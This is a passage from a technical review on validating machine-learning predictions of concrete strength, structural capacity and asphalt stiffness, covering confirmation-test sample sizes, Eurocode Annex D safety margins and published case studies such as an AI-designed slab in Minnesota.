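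Every mix tested in a new laboratory shares that laboratory's bias. If the standard deviation between laboratories is 4%, as in the earlier example of test scatter, it amounts to 1.4 MPa for a 35 MPa concrete. Even a thousand mixes tested in one laboratory would then leave the model's average bias uncertain by about ±2.7 MPa. Sending companion cylinders to a second laboratory helps to separate the laboratory's bias from the model's. *Comparative Assessment of Concrete Compressive Strength Prediction at Industry Scale* used a second laboratory's results to assess variation between laboratories, and staff tested spare cylinders at 56 days when results disagreed or scattered widely. These steps checked the reference data rather than the model. For a fuller test of the model, the outside laboratory should also batch the concrete, since the model may have learned the developer's own mixing habits.

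### Which mixes to cast

Tests on typical mixes show how the model will perform in ordinary use. The developer should draw these mixes at random from the recipes that engineers expect to use, such as those ordered last year, because tests on hand-picked mixes can't show how the model performs on the others.

Tests on mixes near the edge of the applicability domain check whether the developer drew the boundary in the right place. Some of these mixes should have one input close to its limit, and others should combine familiar values in an unusual way. A few mixes from beyond the edge are also useful, to confirm that the software rejects them. These should be counted separately, since the model is not intended to cover them.

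The mixes the optimiser selects need their own test group because selection favours mixes whose performance the model overestimates, as in Upadhye's simulation. An optimiser also tends to return many versions of one recipe, and testing ten near-copies provides little more evidence than testing one. Baten and colleagues had BOxCrete return 50 candidate mixes for each band of carbon emissions. A developer could pick mixes at random from such a list, provided they differ from one another by some minimum amount.

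When a model is used to screen mixes, the test programme should include some mixes that an experienced engineer chose without it. Otherwise, even if the model's candidates turn out strong and low in carbon, there is no way to tell whether the engineer's would have done just as well.

The developer should report results for typical mixes and for the optimiser's mixes separately. Fifty typical mixes without a failure are no evidence about the others, and a pooled failure rate would depend mainly on how many of each the developer cast.

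### Why replicates are not extra mixes

Cylinders from one mix share that mix's deviation from the average, so the developer should count mixes rather than cylinders when planning confirmation tests, as in calibration. Similarly, thirty stiffness readings from one asphalt specimen at different temperatures and frequencies share that specimen's deviation and should not be counted as thirty independent tests.

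Suppose, as before, that the model's error varies between mixes with a standard deviation of 5 MPa, and single tests scatter by 2 MPa. With M mixes and r cylinders from each, the standard error of the average error is

√(5²/M + 2²/(M × r))

A laboratory with 60 cylinders could divide them in several ways.

| Mixes | Cylinders per mix | Standard error of the average (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 2.9 |
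| 20 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.7 |

Treating the 60 cylinders from three mixes as independent would give a standard error of 0.7 MPa, about a quarter of the real one. Two or three replicates per mix are still worthwhile, because they reveal a badly made specimen and stop ordinary test scatter from looking like a model failure. Beyond that, testing another mix is a better use of the laboratory's time.

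### How many mixes

Call a mix a failure if the model overestimates its strength by more than the limit fixed in advance. If a share p of all mixes would fail, the chance that n independent mixes all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5%, this chance is 5.1% with 58 mixes and 4.9% with 59. A developer who sees no failures in 59 mixes can therefore claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such mixes fail. Jose (2023), writing on quality control, gives the general formula, known as the success run theorem:

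n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

where C is the confidence and R is the share of mixes that must pass. For 90% confidence that at least 90% pass, n is 22.

| Mixes tested, no failures | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance that a model failing on 20% of mixes passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Above 78% | 64% |
| 3 | Above 63% | 51% |
| 12 | Above 22% | 7% |
| 20 | Above 14% | 1% |
| 29 | Above 10% | 0.2% |
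| 59 | Above 5% | Almost none |
| 299 | Above 1% | Almost none |

The calculation assumes that the mixes are a random sample of those the model will be used for, and its result applies only to the laboratories and materials in the programme. Even a good model that fails on just 1% of mixes has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 without a failure. Allowing one failure in 93 mixes, or two in 124, supports the same claim and raises that chance to 76% or 87%. The developer has to choose between these plans before casting, because extending a 59-mix programme to 93 after seeing a failure gives a poor model a second chance to pass.

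The unsafe limit must also be wider than an ordinary 95% prediction interval. Intervals with exactly the right coverage miss 5% of the time, so only about one programme in twenty would test 59 mixes without a miss. A developer who wants to check coverage should count the misses and compare them with the three expected among 59 mixes.

With three cylinders per mix, 59 mixes need 177 cylinders and at least four weeks. Testing the stiffness of 59 asphalt mixes would take a technician about six working weeks, at roughly four hands-on hours per mix. This is too much work if the model will only rank trial batches that the laboratory will test anyway, but it is modest if the model will replace tests on hundreds of projects.

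### Three mixes that all agree

Many papers end with tests on a few new specimens and a statement that the results confirm the model. Suppose a developer predicts strengths of 32, 38 and 45 MPa for three new mixes, and the laboratory measures 31, 39 and 43 MPa. The errors are +1, −1 and +2 MPa, R² is 0.92, and no prediction exceeds the 4 MPa limit on unsafe error.

If three mixes are tested and all three pass, then by the count alone up to 63% of all mixes could still fail (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). A model that was unsafe for half of all mixes would pass all three tests one time in eight.

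The sizes of the errors give more information than the count, but not much more with only three mixes. The errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 MPa, but if they are normally distributed, the 95% upper limit on the true standard deviation is 6.7 MPa. An unbiased model with that larger standard deviation would overestimate strength by more than 4 MPa for 28% of mixes. The three results do make a gross fault unlikely, such as a confusion of units or a model that is always 20 MPa too high, so it is worth testing three mixes before paying for sixty.

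### Average bias and unsafe errors

A model can be accurate on average but dangerously wrong for a few mixes, or it can consistently predict slightly too high without making any large error. The programme therefore needs one test for large errors on individual mixes and another for overall bias, both using signed errors (predicted minus measured).

For bias, the developer calculates the average error d and the standard deviation s over n mixes, using the mean of each mix's replicates. The 90% confidence interval is

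d ± t × s/√n

where t comes from a standard table for n − 1 degrees of freedom. The model passes if the whole interval lies within the bias limit. This is stricter than asking whether the bias differs significantly from zero, a test that a small programme will usually pass simply because it is small.

Suppose the bias limit is ±2.5 MPa, the unsafe limit is 4 MPa, and the errors for twelve mixes are −3, −2, −2, −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 11 MPa. The average is 0.4 MPa, s is 3.6 MPa and t is 1.80, so the interval runs from −1.5 to 2.3 MPa and the model passes the bias test. But it overestimated one mix by 11 MPa. With one unsafe error in twelve mixes, the true rate of unsafe errors could be as high as 34% at 95% confidence. If the model had overestimated every mix by 3 to 4 MPa, it would have passed the unsafe-error test and failed the bias test.

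The number of mixes needed to show that an unbiased model is within a limit δ, with an 80% chance of success, is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × s²/δ²

With the earlier standard deviations of 5 MPa between mixes and 2 MPa between tests, a limit of 2.5 MPa requires 40 mixes with one cylinder each, or 37 mixes with three cylinders each, for a total of 111 cylinders.

Which direction is unsafe depends on the property: overestimates for strength and stiffness, but underestimates for a soil's maximum density.

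### Recent laboratory confirmations

Zviazhynski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting concrete strength using machine learning and fresh-state measurements*, trained a random forest on only 29 mixes, of which 20 had 56-day strengths. They then cast two mixes outside the training data, both with slag as half the binder, and crushed three cubes of each at 28 and 56 days.

| | Mix A | Mix B | Training mixes |
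|---|---|---|---|
| Binder (kg/m³) | 339 | 512 | 260–418 |
| Water–binder ratio | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Aggregate–binder ratio | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.9–7.0 |
| Measured 28-day strength (MPa) | 28.0 | 39.3 | 24.5–51.4 |

Choosing one mix inside the training range (Mix A) and one outside it (Mix B) was good design. Surprisingly, without slump as an input, the model overestimated the 28-day strength of Mix A, and the 90% intervals for the prediction and the measurement did not overlap. A range check would not have flagged this mix. Adding the measured slump brought the prediction closer to the measured strength and widened the prediction interval enough to include it. For Mix B, both versions of the model gave intervals that included the measured strength, but these intervals were wide.

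At 56 days, the intervals from the model with slump contained both results, and adding the 28-day strength as an input improved the predictions further. Two successes are weak evidence, because intervals with a true coverage of only 50% would contain both results one time in four. The same laboratory had also made the training mixes, so the test does not show how well the model would predict results from another laboratory. Zviazhynski and colleagues note that they have not tested the model on other cement substitutes, such as calcined clay or fly ash.

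*Data driven modeling and experimental validation of alkali activated materials* (Saleh, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) uses LightGBM to predict the strength of fly-ash geopolymer concrete and a second model to predict LightGBM's errors. Nested cross-validation on a database of more than 1,000 mix designs gave an average R² of 0.837 and an RMSE of 6.05 MPa. On new specimens, a version that corrects errors using the most similar mixes had an R² of 0.866 and a mean absolute error of 2.39 MPa.

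The new specimens seem much easier to predict than those in the database. If the errors are normally distributed, a mean absolute error of 2.39 MPa corresponds to an RMSE of about 3 MPa, half the cross-validation figure. The R² values then imply that strengths had a standard deviation of about 8 MPa in the new set, compared with 15 MPa in the database. Using one laboratory and one set of materials could explain both differences. The result is encouraging for concretes like those specimens, but 6 MPa remains the better estimate of RMSE across the database's full range. How much weight the result deserves also depends on how many distinct mixes were tested and whether the researchers settled on that version of the model before they saw the new results.

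Neither study is large, but both made new concrete. *A Data-Driven Multi-Objective Approach for Predicting Mechanical Performance, Flowability, and Porosity* instead compared its predictions of five properties with published results, using one source for each property. Whoever chose the sources could already see the measurements, so the predictions could not be blind in the same sense. The check was also less demanding than the study's own test set. The refined model's largest error in compressive strength was 31 MPa on its random test data, compared with the error of almost 19 MPa noted earlier for a 150 MPa concrete from the outside source.

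### When each result decides the next mix

A laboratory that wants to find a better mix rather than validate a model can learn faster by testing in sequence. In Bayesian optimisation, the model predicts a strength and a standard deviation for every candidate mix, the laboratory tests the most promising one, and the developer refits the model with the result.

"Most promising" usually means the largest expected improvement over the best mix so far. Suppose the best mix has reached 46 MPa. Candidate A has a predicted strength of 45 MPa with a standard deviation of 2 MPa, and candidate B has 42 MPa with a standard deviation of 6 MPa. With z = (prediction − best)/σ, the expected improvement is

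σ × [φ(z) + z × Φ(z)]

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. This gives 0.4 MPa for A and 0.9 MPa for B, so the laboratory tests B, although its predicted strength is lower. BOxCrete applies the same idea to strength and carbon together, by estimating how far a new mix would extend the set of best available compromises.

Baten and colleagues built their dataset in six phases. They began with 69 mortars, then spent three phases scaling promising recipes up to concrete and varying them. In the fifth phase, they tested four concretes proposed by the model and added the results to the training data. In the sixth, they adjusted the best of these four. On one set of twelve held-out concretes, the RMSE fell from as much as 5.5 ksi (38 MPa) after the mortar phase to 0.73 ksi (5 MPa) at the end. The intervals on the 28-day predictions in the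 first two phases were at most about ±2.4 ksi, which looks far too narrow given the initial errors.

Those twelve concretes were each tested at five ages, giving 60 results, but they count as only twelve mixes. The researchers drew them at random from the same laboratory's programme, in which later mixes refined earlier ones, so the training data can include mixes very similar to a held-out concrete. The RMSE of 0.69 ksi quoted earlier is an average over five such random test sets. The first and fifth sets have identical errors at every age but different overall errors (0.73 and 0.58 ksi), so at least one of the published figures is probably wrong. The researchers warn that the model may not work well with ingredients from other sources.

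A test result used to update a model can't also validate it. The model has been adjusted to match that result, so a small error on it shows only that the fitting worked. The same applies to tests on a new family of materials. Refitting the model to them can reduce its error considerably, as Li and colleagues found with complex cement blends, but measuring the reduced error requires further mixes that weren't used in the refitting.

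Repeated attempts make it more likely that a model will pass by chance. For example, a developer might test each version of a model on ten fresh mixes, require no failures, and refit after every unsuccessful attempt. If refitting never helps and every version fails on 10% of mixes, each attempt has a 35% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 88%. Narrowing the applicability domain to exclude the mixes that failed has the same effect, unless new mixes then confirm the narrower domain.

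If the developer records each prediction before its test, the sequential results fairly show how earlier versions of the model performed on the mixes they selected. They don't show how the final version performs, or how well any version predicts typical mixes. A laboratory that can test 60 mixes might therefore use 40 to improve the model, freeze it, and keep the other 20 for confirmation. If none of the 20 fails, the developer can rule out a failure rate above 14% with 95% confidence.

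### An AI-designed slab in Minnesota

The best-documented industrial trial is a floor slab at a data centre that Meta was building in Rosemount, Minnesota. *AI make lower carbon faster curing concrete* (Meta, 2025) describes the company's work with the concrete supplier Amrize and the University of Illinois, whose laboratory results trained the model. At a batch plant near St Paul, the partners produced mixes that outperformed standard low-carbon ones within two rounds of testing, with minor human adjustments. The contractor then cast trial slabs to check that workers could place and finish the concrete before the mix went into one site support section of a building.

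This was a larger step than an earlier trial at DeKalb. ENR's *Meta tests AI developed lower carbon concrete on data center project* reports that the supplier Ozinga placed about 490 m³ of concrete there in two floor slabs, mostly for a temporary site office but also for a guard shack.

A later report in the trade magazine ENR, *Amrize, Meta Partner on Low-Carbon Concrete for Minnesota Data Center*, gives the most figures for Rosemount. The search for a mix took 18 physical trials. The chosen mix reached 4,000 psi (27.6 MPa) 43% faster than the baseline and shrank 9.5% less on drying. Its embodied carbon was 35% below a regional average. Sulfate-resistance tests were still in progress after the concrete was in the building.

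ENR reports that the model used hundreds of thousands of past cylinder tests, whereas Amrize's *What Is AI-Optimized Concrete?* describes a dataset of just over 100 mixes, which agrees with the published BOxCrete data. ENR also reports that the mix is in use across the whole campus, but Amrize (2025) said only that it could now be used in additional areas, and Meta's *AI for American produced cement and concrete* (2026) likewise describes it as qualified for them. The partners' narrower claims are safer to rely on.

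All these accounts compare the new mix with an older one, and none compares predicted strengths with measured ones. The trial is therefore good evidence that the search produced a useful concrete, but almost no evidence of the model's accuracy. The project did not need evidence of accuracy, because the laboratory and slab tests qualified the mix just as they would one designed by hand. Meta also says that using AI does not change laboratory validation, field trials, engineering sign-off or code compliance.

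## From prediction error to a structural safety margin

Even if confirmation tests show that a model's predictions are right on average, engineers can't use them directly as design strengths, because roughly half of the concretes predicted to reach 40 MPa will be weaker than that. Designers instead start from the characteristic strength, usually the value that 95% of the material should exceed, and then reduce it further.

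European engineers divide the characteristic value by a partial factor and multiply the loads by factors such as 1.35 for the structure's own weight and 1.5 for most variable loads. The reduced resistance must be at least as large as the effect of the increased loads. American engineers usually multiply a nominal strength by a resistance factor below 1 for the same purpose.

The factors follow from a target reliability. *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2005), the British edition of the Eurocode on the basis of structural design, uses a reliability index β of 3.8 over 50 years, or a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. The resistance has to provide 0.8 of β, which puts its design value 3.04 standard deviations below the mean, so the real resistance should have only about a 0.1% chance of being lower than the design value.

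The standard allows engineers to use the published partial factors with test results only if the tests are similar enough to the factors' usual field of application. A factor intended for measured concrete strengths does not account for a model's error in predicting them.

### The Eurocode procedure

Annex D of the standard explains how to derive a margin from tests. Its procedure is for resistance models, usually formulas for the load a beam, column or connection can carry, but the same arithmetic works for predicted concrete strength.

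BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026) is the current edition. Its Annex D still has a clause on resistance models, and each country decides whether to apply the annex. In Britain, the older Eurocodes continue to apply until 30 March 2028 unless an authority or project specifies otherwise. The equations below come from the 2005 text, so an engineer working to the new edition should check them against its clause D.8.

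1. For each test i, enter the measured dimensions and material properties into the model to get the theoretical resistance rₜᵢ. Pair it with the measured resistance rₑᵢ.
2. Calculate the mean correction b = Σ(rₑᵢ × rₜᵢ)/Σ(rₜᵢ²), the slope of the best straight line through the origin. A value below 1 means that the model tends to overestimate.
3. Calculate each error ratio δᵢ = rₑᵢ/(b × rₜᵢ).
4. Take the natural logarithms of the ratios and find their standard deviation s. The coefficient of variation of the model error is V_δ = √(exp(s²) − 1).
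5. Look for systematic differences between tests and predictions. If the scatter is too large, improve the model or divide the tests into subsets.
6. Find V_rt, the coefficient of variation that ordinary variation in the inputs, such as steel strength and dimensions, causes in the predicted resistance. For small values, the total is V_r = √(V_δ² + V_rt²).
7. Calculate the characteristic value r_k and the design value r_d. With at least 100 tests, these are

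r_k = b × r_m × exp(−1.64Q − 0.5Q²)

r_d = b × r_m × exp(−3.04Q − 0.5Q²)

Here r_m is the model's prediction for average inputs, and Q = √ln(V_r² + 1) is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the resistance. The term 0.5Q² is needed because the mean of a log-normal distribution is higher than its median. The ratio r_k/r_d is the partial factor γ_M.

Four illustrative beam tests show the arithmetic.

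| Predicted (kN) | Measured (kN) | Error ratio δ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 1.07 |
| 200 | 190 | 0.93 |
| 300 | 330 | 1.07 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.97 |

The mean correction b is 1.027 and V_δ is 0.073. If hundreds of tests had given this V_δ, and model error were the only uncertainty, the design value would be 0.80 of the corrected prediction. With fewer tests, the multiplier for model error rises from 3.04 to 4.51 for ten tests and 11.40 for four. With four tests, the design value here would fall to 0.43 of the corrected prediction. These multipliers assume independent tests, so ten results from two laboratories should have a larger multiplier than ten from ten laboratories.

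### How much strength the scatter costs

When the sample is large, b = 1, and only model error is included, V_r equals V_δ. Under these conditions, a prediction of 40 MPa gives the following values.

| V | Characteristic value, share of prediction | Characteristic value (MPa) | Design value, share of prediction | Design value (MPa) | γ_M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.845 | 33.8 | 0.735 | 29.4 | 1.15 |
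| 0.20 | 0.709 | 28.3 | 0.537 | 21.5 | 1.32 |
| 0.30 | 0.592 | 23.7 | 0.392 | 15.7 | 1.51 |

The concrete also varies from batch to batch. If this variation and the model error each have a coefficient of variation of 0.10, the combined value V_r is 0.14, and the design value falls from 0.73 to 0.65 of the prediction.

An error in concrete strength may affect a member's capacity less than proportionally. If the capacity rises with the square root of concrete strength, a V of 0.30 in strength becomes about 0.15 in capacity. Combined with an error of 0.10 in the capacity formula, this gives a design value of 0.57 of the predicted capacity. A V of 0.10 in strength would raise the design value to 0.71 of the predicted capacity. A poor strength prediction therefore matters more in some members than in others, and a developer can't calculate the margin without knowing where the engineer will use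 the value.

### A margin from the wrong split

Suppose a developer measures a V of 0.10 under a random split and sets the design value at 0.735 times the prediction. An engineer then uses the model for new mixes, where its errors are larger but still average zero. The probabilities below assume log-normal errors.

| Actual V for new mixes | Chance of being below the supposed characteristic value | Chance of being below the supposed design value |
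|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 23% | 7% |
| 0.30 | 33% | 18% |

The margin meant to fail for one mix in a thousand would fail for almost one in five. An increase in error of this size is realistic. Cirrincione and Grassia's geopolymer model had an RMSE of about 6% of the mean strength under random cross-validation and 33% on withheld clusters. If a developer used these percentages as V, the design value would be 0.84 of the prediction with the first and 0.36 with the second.

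The average error can also shift. If concretes with a new binder are on average 10% weaker than predicted and V stays at 0.10, roughly 2.4% fall below the supposed design value, about twenty times the intended share. The mean correction b can't prevent this if the developer calculated it from familiar mixes.

The lower limit of a 90% prediction interval plays the same role as a characteristic value and can fail on new materials for the same reasons. Conformal prediction is impractical at the design level because a one-sided limit with a 0.1% miss rate needs at least 999 calibration mixes. Annex D needs fewer tests because it assumes a log-normal distribution, but a few hundred tests can't show whether that assumption holds for the weakest 0.1%.

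### What the procedure assumes

Annex D requires test data from identified and sufficiently homogeneous populations. It also assumes that all relevant properties have been measured and that the input variables are uncorrelated. Pooled concrete tables such as Yeh's rarely meet all of these conditions. An Annex D result is valid only for the conditions tested, unless other tests or theory support extending it. ISO's *Timber structures — Determination of characteristic values* (2017) applies the same procedure to large timber assemblies, with the same restriction.

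Using a single V also assumes that the error has no trend with the inputs. Concrete beams without stirrups (steel links that resist shear) tend to fail at a lower average shear stress as they get deeper. Suppose a model ignores this effect and the developer has 100 tests, 90 on small laboratory beams and 10 on deep ones. On average, the small beams fail at 1.03 times the predicted stress and the deep ones at 0.73 times, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in each group.

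If the predicted stresses are similar throughout, b is 1.00 and the pooled V is 0.12, so the design value is 0.69 times the prediction. About three in ten deep beams would be weaker than that. Step 5 should reveal the trend, but only if the tests include enough deep beams.

Flexible models create a further problem when the developer calculates V from the training tests. An extreme example is a lookup table that returns the recorded result for every tested beam. All its error ratios are 1, so b is 1, V_δ is 0, and the procedure adds no margin for model error, even though the table can't predict the result for an untested beam.

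A traditional formula has the same defect to a much smaller degree. Fitting five coefficients to 242 tests understates the scatter by less than 1%. A boosted-tree model can fit much more of the random error in each test, and a simple count of coefficients cannot correct for that.

The remedy is to calculate b and V_δ from the saved predictions of a cross-validation grouped by test programme.

### Machine-learning models of headed studs

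Headed studs are short steel connectors that join a steel beam to the concrete slab above it. Degtyarev and Hicks (2022), in *Reliability-based design shear resistance of headed studs in solid slabs*, applied Annex D to nine machine-learning models that predict the shear force a stud can carry. They used data from 242 laboratory tests in normal-weight concrete and 90 in lightweight concrete, and randomly chose 80% of each set for training. Four of the models for normal-weight concrete gave these results.

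| Model | Training RMSE (kN) | Test RMSE (kN) | V_δ | V_rt | Extra reduction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 10.6 | 14.8 | 0.067 | 0.081 | 1.00 |
| LightGBM | 9.3 | 14.7 | 0.061 | 0.095 | 0.96 |
| Neural network | 13.4 | 16.5 | 0.079 | 0.150 | 0.80 |
| Single decision tree | 9.8 | 19.9 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.75 |

Each model's reduction coefficient applies in addition to the Eurocode's partial factor of 1.25 for studs. CatBoost's mean prediction must therefore still be divided by 1.25 to give a design value, even though its coefficient is 1.00. The paper is confusing on this point, because it describes the prediction multiplied by the coefficient as the design resistance. Its comparison of design resistances seems to omit the division by 1.25, since the measured strengths average 0.999 times the CatBoost values.

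The researchers calculated V_δ from all 242 tests, including the training data. For LightGBM, the RMSE was 10.6 kN on all the tests and 14.7 kN on the test set alone. Scaling V_δ in the same proportion raises it from 0.061 to about 0.085 and lowers the design value by about 4%. This small correction accounts only for error on randomly chosen tests. If V_δ were 0.15 on a new test programme, the design value would be about 18% lower than the published calculation gives. The study didn't hold out whole programmes, so V_δ for a new programme is unknown.

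Even so, the models compare favourably with existing formulas. On normal-weight concrete, the measured strength averages 1.28 times the American code formula's prediction, with a coefficient of variation of 0.174. For LightGBM, the figures are 1.00 and 0.058. LightGBM's RMSE on the test set is also about a third lower than the 21.6 kN that the best simple formulas achieve on the whole database.

The researchers calculated an American resistance factor of 0.77 for LightGBM at the stricter of two reliability targets, whereas the code uses 0.65 for studs outside composite beams. After these factors are applied, the design strength is about half of the average measured strength with the code formula and 77% with LightGBM. If the model's scatter rose to 0.15 on new test programmes, its factor would fall to 0.67, so much of the benefit could remain after a moderate loss of accuracy. The factor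 would fall further if the model also overestimated strength on average in those programmes.

### Beams tested mostly on a computer

Full-size beam tests are expensive, so researchers often train capacity models on simulations. In *Probabilistic resistance predictions of laterally restrained cellular steel beams* (2024), Degtyarev, Hicks and colleagues used NGBoost to predict the capacity of steel beams with rows of round holes. They trained and calibrated it on 14,094 simulated beams and treated the simulations as physical tests in the Annex D calculation.

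The model reproduced the simulations with a V_δ of about 0.014. The researchers had checked the simulation method against ten physical tests, where the ratio of measured to simulated strength had a coefficient of variation of 0.022. The simulation error was therefore larger than the model error used in the calibration. The physical beams were also smaller than the simulated ones and carried concentrated rather than uniform loads, and none of the ten tests covered the two shear failures that the model is supposed to predict.

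The calibration for S460, the strongest steel, has another weakness. The simulations used nominal yield strengths of 275, 355 and 460 MPa. NGBoost's trees predict a constant above the highest strength in their training data, so ordinary variation in the strength of S460 steel barely changes the prediction. This probably explains why V_rt was 0.001 for S460 but 0.088 for S355. Real S460 beams vary with the strength of their steel, but the calculation treated the model's insensitivity as a lack of variation in the beams.

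For S460, Annex D gave a partial factor of 1.04, while a reliability analysis that also included the variation in loads gave 1.27. Part of the difference may come from the fixed multiplier of 0.8 on β, which applies only when the standard deviation of the load effect is between 0.16 and 7.6 times that of the resistance. That condition may not hold when the resistance has almost no variation.

Degtyarev and colleagues recommend 1.09 for all three grades together, which is less than the value required for S460 alone in their own analysis. A developer should check the margin separately for each group of members that an engineer might build, as with the coverage of prediction intervals. The researchers propose using the model to choose beam sizes in preliminary design, when the sizes can still be checked later by other means.

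### Beam shear and withheld test programmes

Shear in concrete beams is a popular subject for machine learning because laboratories have published many tests. In *Suitability of Mechanics-Based and Optimized Machine Learning-Based Models*, David, Olalusi and colleagues compared seven machine-learning models with three mechanics-based ones, using 784 tests on slender beams without stirrups. XGBoost reached an R² of 0.974.

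That score isn't enough to set a margin. If the beams vary so much in size that the standard deviation of their capacities equals the mean, an R² of 0.974 corresponds to an RMSE of 16% of the mean capacity. That error, in kilonewtons, could be trivial for a large beam but exceed the capacity of a small one. Annex D uses ratios for this reason, and a developer should report V_δ for each range of beam depth.

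*Machine Learning for Shear Strength of Reinforced Concrete Beams* uses 1,436 tests on beams and one-way slabs, divided by whether the member meets the American code's minimum for shear reinforcement. This division is sensible because members with and without enough stirrups resist shear differently. *Design of concrete-filled steel tubular columns using data-driven methods* uses more than 3,200 column tests and, like the stud study, calibrates reduction factors for its models.

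Tests on corroded beams are scarce. In *Shear capacity prediction and reliability analysis of corroded reinforced concrete beams*, Simwanda, David and colleagues used a neural network to generate 10,000 synthetic samples. Synthetic samples may help a model fit a smoother relationship, but they contain no new measurements. A developer who applies Annex D should count only the physical tests, because counting the synthetic samples would wrongly justify the large-sample multiplier.

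None of these studies provides a V for whole test programmes that were absent from training. Evidence from soil mechanics suggests that such a V could differ greatly from one based on a random split. Hicks, a geotechnical researcher at Delft and not the co-author of the stud study, worked on models that estimate the shear strength of clay from its resistance to a cone pushed into the ground. The models were trained on 526 results from 12 regions and performed poorly in grouped cross-validation. This is a reason to run the same test on beam models before relying on a margin from a random split, although it doesn't give a margin for beams.

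### Less scatter, but fewer checks at the edges

Lower scatter can save material without reducing safety. Slobbe (2022), in *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*, compared two conventional code formulas for shear in concrete and found that the more accurate one allowed about 13% more design resistance at the same target reliability. A machine-learning model could extend that gain if its scatter remained low on new members.

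The main objection concerns members near the edge of the data. In the stud database, only two tests used studs about 32 mm in diameter, both in weak concrete. As a result, the LightGBM model predicted no increase in strength between 25 and 32 mm, so Degtyarev and Hicks limited the model to studs of 16 to 25 mm. Within that range, some models, especially XGBoost, still predicted that stronger concrete would weaken the connection. The researchers attribute this to the small number of tests.

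A formula makes such faults easier to find. In one of the simple stud equations in their comparison, the stud's strength is proportional to the fourth root of the concrete strength, so anyone can calculate that doubling the concrete strength adds 19%. The equation's error ratios had a coefficient of variation of 0.130, compared with LightGBM's 0.058, but an engineer can see how it behaves between and beyond the tests. Haghbin, Jalón Ramírez and colleagues, in *Shear resistance in high-strength concrete beams without shear reinforcement*, likewise used genetic programming, which searches for equations, to get a transparent model. An equation can still be wrong outside its data, especially if an algorithm chose it only for its fit. A formula based on equilibrium and a known failure mechanism gives the engineer a separate reason to trust or reject a result.

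Software can hide these differences. *A Data-Driven Machine Learning Approach for Predicting Axial Load Capacity* (2025), a study of steel storage racks, offers an interface that engineers can use without programming experience. This ease of use makes it more important for the software to show a design value and reject inputs outside the tested range. The stud application does both, but the engineer has to check whether its design value includes the partial factor.

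Annex D also has a shorter route for a model that many earlier tests support. If those tests have established an upper limit on V_r, one further test can provide a characteristic value. With a V_r of 0.17, the characteristic value is 0.60 of the new result, or 0.70 of the average of two or three new results that agree closely. An engineer with an unusual beam could therefore use the model to choose the beam's size and base the final capacity on a test of the beam itself.

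## From predicted stiffness and density to pavement design

A road usually wears out under millions of wheel loads, each far too small to break it, so an error in the predicted stiffness of the asphalt leads to an error in the expected life of the road. Predicted soil density matters during construction, because it sets the target for compacting the ground under the road.

### From stiffness to cracks and ruts

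Mechanistic-empirical design has five steps.

1. Choose trial thicknesses for the layers and divide the design life into periods of similar temperature and traffic. Read the asphalt's stiffness in each period from its master curve, using the pavement temperature and the traffic speed.
2. Treat the road as a stack of elastic layers and calculate the strains under a wheel. Horizontal stretching at the bottom of the asphalt starts fatigue cracks, and vertical squeezing of the layers causes ruts.
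3. Put the stretching strain into a fatigue function, which gives N, the number of wheel passes that would crack the asphalt if conditions never changed.
4. Divide the passes expected in each period, n, by that period's N, and add the fractions to get the total damage, D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …
5. Convert the damage into a cracked area and the vertical strains into a rut depth, using functions that researchers calibrated on roads in service. If either exceeds its limit, change the design and repeat.

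### Measured or predicted stiffness

The American design guide accepts the dynamic modulus at several input levels. Zeiada, Obaid and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking Classical and Deep Machine Learning Models for Predicting Hot Mix Asphalt* that Level 1 uses laboratory measurements of the mix, while Levels 2 and 3 estimate the modulus from the mix's composition and the binder's properties. At Level 3, default values replace measurements of the binder. Benson, Jeong and Jung (2024) write in *Data-driven Prediction of Dynamic Complex Modulus for Non-conventional Asphalt Mixtures* that many designers rely on estimates because their laboratories lack the equipment, technicians, time or money for the test. A machine-learning predictor would therefore often replace a formula for estimating the modulus rather than a laboratory test.

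The best-known formula bears the name of the American pavement engineer Matthew Witczak. It has the form

log₁₀|E\*| = A + B/(1 + e^(−0.603 − 0.313 log₁₀ f − 0.394 log₁₀ η))

where f is the loading frequency and η is the binder's viscosity at the test temperature. A depends mainly on the dust, air voids and binder in the mix, and B depends on the coarser aggregate. The formula gives an S-shaped curve that rises from A for a soft, slowly loaded mix to A + B for a stiff one.

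Rondinella, Daneluz and colleagues, in *Improved predictions of asphalt concretes' dynamic modulus and phase angle*, trace the formula to 1,430 measurements on 149 mixes, to which Witczak's team later added 1,320 measurements on 56 more. Together, these 205 mixes outnumber those in any of the recent machine-learning studies described below. Even so, Belhaj, Valentin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Factors Influencing Dynamic Modulus Prediction* that the accuracy of such formulas can vary significantly between countries.

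Researchers also have to copy the formula correctly when they compare a new model with it. Rondinella's team prints plus signs on two terms for the aggregate retained on the No. 4 sieve, where Zeiada's team prints minus signs. For a mix with half its aggregate on that sieve, the plus signs more than double the calculated stiffness. If the plus signs are only a misprint, the comparison is unaffected, but if the researchers calculated with them, their machine-learning model was compared with an unfairly weak baseline.

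Awed, Awaad and colleagues (2023) report in *Boosting Hot Mix Asphalt Dynamic Modulus Prediction Using Statistical and Machine Learning* that a database used to train several machine-learning models has some records without actual measurements of the binder's stiffness and phase angle (the lag between stress and strain). Witczak and Bari assembled the database of 7,400 records for a later formula that uses both properties as inputs.

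### Hundreds of readings from a few mixes

Rondinella and colleagues had a dataset of nine asphalt mixes, each tested at six or seven temperatures and ten frequencies. After averaging three specimens, they had 560 rows but only nine independent recipes. Nine of their twelve inputs describe the mix and do not change with the test conditions, so even a linear formula would have as many coefficients for the recipe as there were recipes to learn from.

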